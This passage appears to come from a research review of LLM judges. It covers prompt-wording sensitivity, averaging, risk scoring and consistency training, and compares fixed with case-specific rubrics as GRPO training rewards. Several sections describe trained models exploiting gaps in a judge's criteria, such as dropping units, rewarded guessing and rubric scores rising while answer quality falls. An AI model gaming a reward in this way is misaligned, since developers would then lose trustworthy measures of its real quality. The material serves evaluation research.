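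The fall was smallest when the judge checked whether a source text supported an answer (0.69), and next smallest when it checked an answer's correctness against a reference answer (0.47). It was largest when the judge rated the overall quality of open-ended answers (0.28) or chatbot replies (0.26). Having a text to check against may help, but it doesn't guarantee stability, since judges that rated how closely an answer matched a reference text reached only 0.39.

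Rewording the prompt can also change which model ranks first. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models with each wording. On factual questions, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. On one set of everyday conversations, the ranking never changed, even though judges' verdicts on open-ended answers were among the least stable. The most likely explanation is that the four models' scores were closer together on the factual questions, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

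Bellibatlu and colleagues found smaller effects. Their 880 items ask a judge to decide whether a statement is true, rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, pick the more relevant of two passages, or pick the better of two responses. Each judge saw each item in two wordings, and also saw a prompt repeated unchanged. This lets the researchers separate the effect of wording from the judge's ordinary noise:

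cost of rewording = agreement between identical prompts − agreement between wordings

Llama 3 8B always gave the same coherence rating when the prompt was identical, but only 66.8% of the time when it was reworded, a drop of 33.2 points. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreement fell only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%. This smaller drop does not mean its ratings were more consistent, since they already differed about a third of the time on identical prompts. The main averages therefore exclude any result with less than 90% agreement between identical prompts.

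The average loss was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for true statements, 4.5 for preferred responses and 3.4 for relevant passages. After the researchers allowed for similarities between judges from the same developer, only the losses for coherence and true statements were clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important.

Much of the loss of consistency in coherence ratings comes from the five-point scale, which gives a rating more ways to change. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most of the original changes were between neighbouring scores.

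### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from the measures. Bellibatlu and colleagues used raw agreement for their main result, while Subasic and colleagues used kappa, which can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same. If a judge's verdicts match on 92% of replies under two wordings, kappa is 0.84 when the verdicts are split evenly between yes and no, but only 0.16 when the judge approves 95% of replies under each wording. Half the statements in JudgeSense are true and half are false, so correcting for chance would matter less there.

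The two studies also reworded their prompts differently. The JudgeSense instructions are short, and a program checked that both versions allowed the same set of answers and that "yes" meant the same thing in each. In the other study, Claude's versions could also change the judge's role, the layout of the criteria and the explanation of the scale. People who compared those versions rated them 76 out of 100 on average for describing the same task, so some of the larger effect may come from small differences in meaning.

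Even careful researchers can miss such differences. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark partly because one reworded question reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less stable. Nobody has independently confirmed that the new pairs are equivalent.

Neither study tested criteria written for each case, but both are relevant to the choice. A judge with a fixed prompt is just as sensitive to wording, but reruns can't show how another wording would have changed the verdicts because every case gets the same one. If a model writes new criteria for each run, the wording changes every time, and its effects add to the judge's ordinary noise. Freezing the criteria after the first run prevents this, but the developer then has one arbitrary wording per case instead of one for the whole test.

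Searching for the best wording is unlikely to solve the problem. On the three datasets where Subasic and colleagues had human scores, the original prompt ranked third or fourth out of five, but its correlation with those scores was always within 0.02 of the best prompt's. The wordings were about equally good overall but disagreed about individual cases.

### Averaging over several wordings

When several prompts are equally good but make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. The table shows how well scores correlated with human scores in Subasic and colleagues' tests.

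| Dataset | Original wording | Average of five wordings | Only cases where most wordings agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Averaging helped on all three datasets. The last column has better results still, but it leaves out every case where no score had a majority among the five wordings. Across all the rating tasks in the study, 41% of cases had no majority score. A developer who needs a score for every response can't drop these cases. Using the average for them and the majority score for the rest did better on Upheld than averaging throughout, but worse on the other two datasets.

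Subasic and colleagues also didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the gain may come from judging each case more than once. However, repetition alone did little to improve accuracy in Jwa and colleagues' tests.

Five wordings cost five times as much as one. To save calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict will match the majority, so that the judge uses the other wordings only when it probably won't. They put the cost at about two calls per case, but this looks too low. Their calculation assumes that 69% of all cases stop after one call, whereas 69% is the share of *stable* cases that the classifier recognises. In the rating tasks, only 44% of cases are stable in this sense. The classifier also wrongly passes 15% of the unstable ones, so the share that stops after one call is

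0.44 × 0.69 + 0.56 × 0.15 = 0.39

The remaining 61% take 4.2 calls on average, because sampling can stop once a majority is certain. The overall average is 0.39 + 0.61 × 4.2, or about three calls per case, which is still a reduction, though a smaller one. Averaging is hardly worthwhile for yes-or-no tasks, because the first verdict matched the majority 94.7% of the time.

The same method would work with case-specific criteria. A developer could have a model write several checklists for each request and average the scores, much as DeepSeek-GRM adds up scores from several sets of principles. This would reduce the effect of one odd checklist, but it wouldn't add a fact missing from all of them.

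### Finding the verdicts to doubt

A developer can also use inconsistency to decide which verdicts a person should check. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) studied panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks. The majority verdict was wrong in 19% to 37% of cases. On Chatbot Arena, "wrong" means that the verdict differed from the human preference.

Their method gives each case a risk score without using any correct answers. It combines three warning signs:

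- *u*, how close the panel as a whole is to being undecided
- *c*, how uncertain each judge is, and how badly its confidence fits what the other judges' verdicts would predict
- *s*, how much the judges' preferences shift when the researchers swap the responses or change the rubric

The method converts each sign to a percentile, so 0.9 means higher than in 90% of a set of comparison cases. Then

risk = 1 − ((1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s))^(1/3)

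In one case, a panel split three to two and chose the wrong response. Its percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a risk of 1 − (0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246)^(1/3), or 0.79.

The method can also flag a unanimous panel. In one case from Chatbot Arena, every judge picked the response that a human had labeled as worse. The first two signs were unremarkable, at 0.652 and 0.482, but the preferences shifted more after a swap than in almost any comparison case. The risk score was 0.967.

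Averaged over the five benchmarks, the panels were wrong on about 27% of cases. Among the half with the lowest risk scores, they were wrong on 14.7%. When the half was chosen using only the panel's average uncertainty, the error rate was 17.4%, so most of the benefit came from detecting when the panel was undecided. Two of the benchmarks had no swapped or reworded runs, so their risk scores used only the first two signs.

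Even in the lowest-risk half, about one verdict in seven was wrong. These errors are hard to spot in advance, like the confident errors that selective learning does not correct.

### Training a judge to be consistent

Averaging and human checks add work to every test, so some researchers try to train the judge itself to be consistent. *FairJudge* describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained in three stages. The model first learned to imitate judgements made with explicit rubrics, then to prefer sound judgements over ones swayed by the answers' order, length or formatting. The last stage used reinforcement learning to make its pointwise and pairwise verdicts agree.

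The reward in that last stage compares the judge's verdicts with reference scores. For a pair, the judge gets 2 points if its choice matches the order of the two reference scores and none if it doesn't. For a single answer, it gets 2 points minus the distance between its score and the reference score, with a minimum of zero. The judge learns to match one set of references in both formats, which should make its verdicts consistent. This is safer than rewarding only agreement among the judge's own verdicts, because a judge could achieve that by giving every answer a 7 and calling every pair a tie. However, the judge also learns any mistakes in the references.

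After training, the judge's pointwise and pairwise verdicts were consistent on 65.5% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from and 46 to 54% for seven other models. The test cases came from the same source as the training data, so the gain could be smaller on other data. Accuracy also improved, as agreement with human labels on a separate test rose from 69.6% to 76.8% (74.5% without the last training stage).

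### Agreement without correctness

Consistent verdicts are not always accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges scored 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average, on a scale of 0 to 100.

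Agreement between different judges looks like better evidence, because they are less likely to share the same quirks. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether a developer can improve a rubric by making judges agree. They split each rubric into clauses and had five judges apply them to a sample of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. Claude received the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, but no human scores. As a control, Han and Kim had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

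The table shows the results on SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had rated. The last column uses the judges' average scores.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Split into clauses, not rewritten | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

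Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, well beyond what chance would explain. Their agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small improvement is still possible, but the judges clearly gained far more agreement with each other than with the experts. The change in agreement with the experts was slightly more favorable when the other clauses were rewritten, though that difference could be due to chance.

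Suppose a clause requires a summary to cover "the important points" of an article. Some judges accept a summary that covers only the main event, while others reject it for omitting the causes. An editor could rewrite the clause to require the causes, and the judges would then agree. If the experts cared only about the main event, the judges would agree on the wrong standard. The judges' disagreement shows that the clause is unclear, but the editor can learn its intended meaning only from the experts or their original instructions.

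The result comes mainly from one dataset. On HealthBench, the procedure had no detectable effect on either kind of agreement, perhaps because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the cases. On a set of chatbot conversations, agreement among judges rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the threshold for a meaningful effect.

The rewriting also affected consistency between reruns unevenly. On SummEval, the two small judges from OpenAI and Google repeated their scores more often with the new clauses, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated theirs less often.

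In one preliminary check, two judges made the same plain mistake. A HealthBench criterion was met only if the response did not ask the user follow-up questions, and the response consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response broke the rule, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small judge in the panel, also marked it as met.

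### What judges share with each other and with people

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured how far agreement among LLM judges reflects agreement with people. Five LLM judges and three people scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
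|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

For linguistic acceptability, two judges agree as well as two people do, but a judge and a person agree much less. If judges and people were both noisy measures of the same quality, the correlation between a judge and a person should be roughly the geometric mean of the judge-judge and person-person correlations, √(0.356 × 0.357), or about 0.36. The measured correlation is 0.21, which random error doesn't explain, so the judges evidently share a standard that differs from the one people share. The gap is much smaller for task quality, which depends on requirements a judge can verify, with an expected correlation of 0.50 and a measured one of 0.42.

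Mukherjee and colleagues treat hallucination as a subjective quality. That is debatable, since whether an answer invents facts should be checkable, although an LLM judge or a person without a source text may have to guess.

The paper concludes that adding more judges brings the average closer to the judges' shared standard rather than to the human one. Its figures make averaging look better than this suggests. It reports angles between sets of scores, whose cosines are the correlations given here. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation with the average of two people is about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for the average of five judges, and 0.43 for a third person. For hallucinations, the figures are 0.29, 0.41 and 0.44. The paper projects that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall slightly short of one person on both qualities. On task quality, the average of five judges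 did better than one person, with 0.63 against 0.55. Averaging therefore removes much of the random error, but it can't correct a standard that all the judges share.

### What this means for the two kinds of criteria

No study described here compares fixed and case-specific criteria on all five kinds of consistency. The little direct evidence slightly favours plain, fixed instructions. It includes the results on order and Roy and colleagues' finding that judges agreed with each other most when their list had only four general criteria. But simple criteria can produce agreement by leaving out whatever is hard to judge.

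With case-specific criteria, too, agreement among judges doesn't show that the criteria describe the right standard. In the savings question from RubricBench, a model's checklist rewarded the response that invented an interest rate. Judges that followed the checklist faithfully would all choose that response, so they would agree more but be less accurate. The human-written criteria, by contrast, raised the judges' accuracy and made it more similar from judge to judge.

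Mistakes in the two kinds of criteria also spread differently. If a developer misreads an ambiguous clause while revising a fixed prompt, the error affects every case the clause applies to, but a modest set of human verdicts may expose it because there is only one prompt to check. A misreading in a case-specific list affects only one request, but the same set of verdicts would cover few of the 500 lists in a typical test. A developer using case-specific criteria could have several judges apply each list and send a person the criteria they disagree on most. That person should also read some lists on which all the judges agree, because the judges may all have made the same mistake.

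## Fixed and case-specific criteria as training rewards

Gaps in the criteria do more damage in training than in a test, because the model gradually learns to write whatever the judge rewards. If a checklist for translating medicine labels doesn't mention units, a test will overrate the few translations that leave them out. A model trained with that checklist loses no reward by leaving units out of every translation, and gains some if another criterion favours brevity.

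Training also weakens one of the main arguments for a fixed prompt, because the usual algorithm never compares scores from different requests.

### Why rewards don't need a common scale

That algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each request, the model in training writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores them all. GRPO then turns each score into an *advantage*, using a formula that Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, set out clearly:

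advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model writes four responses to each of the two requests from the leaderboard example, the conversion with two easy criteria and the meal plan with ten hard ones.

| Request | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
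|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% | 75% | 25 points | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Meal plan | 50%, 50%, 30%, 30% | 40% | 10 points | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

A score of 50% is more encouraging for a meal plan than for a conversion. If a stricter list of criteria lowered every meal plan's score by 10 points, the advantages would stay the same, because GRPO measures each score against the average for its group. GRPO therefore needs the same list only for the responses in one group, while a leaderboard needs it for every model.

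Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a judge's small mistakes. Meal plans that scored 41%, 41%, 39% and 39% would get the same advantages as those in the table. Suppose three responses score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and a fourth deserves 0.5. The correct mean is 0.6, so training should discourage the fourth. If the judge mistakenly gives it 0.7, the mean rises to 0.65 and training encourages it instead.

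In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found such reversals in real training groups. They also had GPT-5.5 edit responses that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion, deleting everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%.

### Training with fixed and case-specific rubrics

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues compared fixed and case-specific criteria as training rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with 16 responses per request and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For the plain reward, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without any criteria. The fixed rubric used their four general criteria, weighted equally. GPT-4o used reference answers to write the case-specific rubrics in the table.

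The researchers trained one set of models on medical questions and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. They trained another set on science questions and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Score against a reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Fixed rubric, weighted sum | 24.7% | 34.9% |
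| Case-specific rubrics, weighted sum | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Case-specific rubrics, one overall mark | 31.9% | 36.6% |

On HealthBench, the fixed rubric did no better than the plain score. Case-specific rubrics did better, but part of their lead came from letting the judge give one overall mark. When both kinds of rubric were scored with a weighted sum, the case-specific rubrics led by 5.1 points. The lead was only 0.9 points when OpenAI's o3-mini, rather than GPT-4o, wrote the case-specific rubrics.

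A second experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. Here every case-specific rubric produced one overall mark.

| Reward | Held-out HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Plain score | 23.9% |
| Score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

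In a separate set of runs on the same data, the fixed rubric reached 29.0% and the model-written rubrics with reference answers reached 37.2%. This is the study's best evidence for tailoring criteria to each case, because the gap is 8.2 points and the scoring method was apparently the same.

The model-written rubrics scored 35.9% in one set of runs and 37.2% in another with what seems to be the same setup, so a difference of about a point means little. The model-written and physicians' rubrics are effectively tied. Removing the weights also made little difference, giving 37.6%, and removing the pitfall criteria gave 38.4%.

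### Testing on the same kind of criteria

HealthBench scores answers against lists of criteria, so a model trained on such lists may do well by learning to cover many points. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the trained models could have learned to produce answers it overrates and then received inflated test scores.

This worry is more serious because even a weak model's rubrics did far better than the plain score. Without reference answers, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, and rubrics from the much stronger GPT-4o led to 34.2%. The weak model's rubrics may have been good guidance, or being graded against a list may have mattered more than the list's contents.

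GPQA is a useful check because its questions have right answers. With one overall mark, the case-specific rubrics beat the plain score by 2.5 points when GPT-4o wrote them and by 4.5 when o3-mini did, but with a weighted sum they did worse than the plain score. Standard deviations across four evaluation runs were as high as five points, and a revised version of the paper lowers the largest relative gain from 13% to 7%. The GPQA results therefore only weakly support the HealthBench result.

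*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested this more directly by comparing two models trained to write machine-learning research plans, one on generic criteria and the other on both generic and specific criteria. Judges who didn't see the training rubrics preferred the second model's plans in 63.4% of comparisons. They preferred them in 88.0% of comparisons for meeting the stated requirements, but in only 16.2% for feasibility. Adding the specific criteria evidently made the model better at meeting requirements but made its plans harder to carry out.

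*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of case-specific medical criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the shared consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judges given no rubric preferred the original model's answers in 66% and 94% of pairs. For creative and other writing, however, the same judges almost always preferred the trained model. Since most of HealthBench's criteria are conversation-specific, an overall score like the one Gunjal and colleagues reported could rise even if performance on the more general criteria got worse.

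The researchers blame the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one, as in the bicarbonate example. They grouped the same criteria, word for word, into a few sets that counted only if every criterion in the set was met, so the model gains little from meeting an easy criterion unless it also meets the rest of the set. Suppose three of ten equally weighted criteria form a set. Meeting one of them is worth 0.1 in a weighted sum, but in the set it is worth 0.3 multiplied by the chance that the other two are met. That comes to 0.24 if each of the other two has a 90% chance, and only 0.012 if each has a 20% chance.

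This grouping recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge mark the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that one overall mark works better than adding up separate marks.

### Reference answers and the gap on RubricBench

On RubricBench, judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human criteria than with their own. In Gunjal and colleagues' second experiment, a model trained with model-written rubrics did as well as one trained with physicians' rubrics. Reference answers may explain much of the difference between these results. The models on RubricBench were given only the request, whereas a model with a reference answer can copy the right dose into a criterion.

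In the first experiment, a judge given the reference answer but no criteria did nearly as well as the best rubrics. In the second, the reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 points of the 12-point gain over the plain score. Much of the apparent benefit of tailored criteria therefore comes from information about the case.

Reference answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because rubrics written without them still achieved about three quarters of the gain that physicians' rubrics did. Flawed rubrics may matter less in training than on RubricBench, which selected pairs where the worse response looked better. A 7-billion-parameter model often writes responses that differ in obvious ways, and a bad rubric affects only one request among thousands.

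Errors in the same direction won't cancel out. If many lists of criteria give credit for a confident calculation based on an invented interest rate, as the model's list did for the savings question, training will teach the model to guess, and HealthBench scores might not reveal the problem.

### Criteria that stop teaching

A criterion affects training only while some responses in a group meet it and others don't. If all eight responses meet it, or none do, it adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the mean removes that amount.

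*RuACT* (2026) measured how often all responses get the same result on a criterion when GRPO trains Qwen3-4B on Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics. Over 122,768 observations, every response met the criterion 35.7% of the time and none did 25.2% of the time, so about 61% of observations gave the model nothing to learn from. Giving such a criterion more weight doesn't help, because it still adds the same amount to every response's score, which cancels when GRPO compares them.

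The problem gets worse as the model improves. In *DRACO* (2026), a study of training agents for long tasks, rewards from fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s within about 25 steps and stayed there. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when all the responses in a group got the same score, it was almost always because they all met every criterion.

Several methods therefore revise the criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) was an early example. Yu and colleagues drop every criterion on which all the responses in a group get the same verdict. A model then compares the stronger and weaker responses and writes new criteria that separate them. The criteria can change between steps because GRPO doesn't need scores to be comparable from one step to the next.

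*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of one revision to a shared rubric for writing scripts. It compares two training runs that started from the same model and used the same data, one with the old rubric and one with the revised one. The run with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty.

In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested rubric revision with both shared and case-specific criteria. Their system records the faults of the model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and earlier changes to the rubric. GPT-5.1 uses this record to decide what to change next.

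| Criteria | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.7 | 35.0 |
| Case-specific, never revised | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| One shared rubric, revised | 35.6 | 41.1 |
| Case-specific, revised | 36.0 | 41.6 |

A single rubric shared by all requests and regularly revised beat case-specific rubrics that stayed fixed. When the case-specific rubrics were revised too, they scored only about half a point higher than the shared one. This counts against the argument that criteria have to be specific to each case, but the comparison isn't quite even. The system revised the shared rubric at every step, while it could revise a case-specific one only when that request came up again. It could also use correct answers when diagnosing the model's faults, so some of the gain from revision may come from that extra information.

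Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that updating the criteria and the model together can create feedback loops. If the model's answers shape the criteria, they may drift towards what the model already does. Fan and Yoon guard against this by accepting a revised criterion only if it keeps the original requirement and brings the judge's verdicts closer to reference verdicts on held-out cases.

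### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

Another option is to keep the criteria and change how much each one counts. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing, where a hard question says more about a strong student than an easy one does. They treat each response as having an unknown quality, z, and each criterion as having two properties:

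P(response meets criterion) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty, b, is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. For a response whose quality is half a unit above the difficulty, the chance is 84% if a is 2 and 60% if a is 0.5.

The reward is the value of z that best fits all of a response's verdicts, given a starting assumption about how quality varies. Suppose two criteria have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. One response meets only the first criterion, and another meets only the second. A sum with equal weights would give them the same score. If quality is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates of z are about 0.36 and −0.36, so the first response gets the higher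 reward.

A small network predicts both properties from the text of the request and the criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts as the model changes. With Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the average share of criteria met on four datasets to 75.1%, compared with 73.4% for ordinary GRPO. Updating the network during training accounted for 0.5 points of that gain. With two other models, the method scored within 0.2 points of ordinary GRPO. Each result comes from one training run, and the measure is again a rubric score.

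The savings in judging time are more convincing. The method can use only the criteria likely to reveal the most about the current responses. With half the criteria, it came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them, and judging took about half as long.

The weights measure how informative each criterion is, not how important it is. The method assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion. If polished, thorough answers often recommend a dangerous dose, the method will give the dose criterion less weight because it will look like a poor guide to quality. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities separately when a rubric involves trade-offs.

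### When judges disagree about a reward

Even with good criteria, the results of training depend on the judge that applies them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base five times with the same medical rubrics and a different judge each time. The trained models scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench, compared with 25.7% before training. Choosing a different judge could therefore reduce the gain from training by more than half.

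Averaging two judges' scores worked less well than using the better judge alone. The model scored 29.6% when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 33.8% with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 30.7% with the average of the two. The researchers then removed the influence of responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, about 5% of the total, by replacing each disputed score with the group's mean, which makes its advantage zero. This raised the result to 34.7%. Another pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, reached 36.4% when the method also gave more weight to the more confident judge.

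The size of these gains is uncertain. In a smaller test with the first pair, the score was 31.4% with no responses removed, 27.3% with 2% removed, and 33.0% with 5% removed. Removing 2% of responses is unlikely to lower the score by about four points, so separate training runs probably differ by several points for other reasons. On GPQA, where Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times, the best combination scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that wasn't significant.

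Removing disputed responses also does not correct mistakes that both judges make. It may discard a useful warning, since one judge may have given a response a low score for a danger that the other missed.
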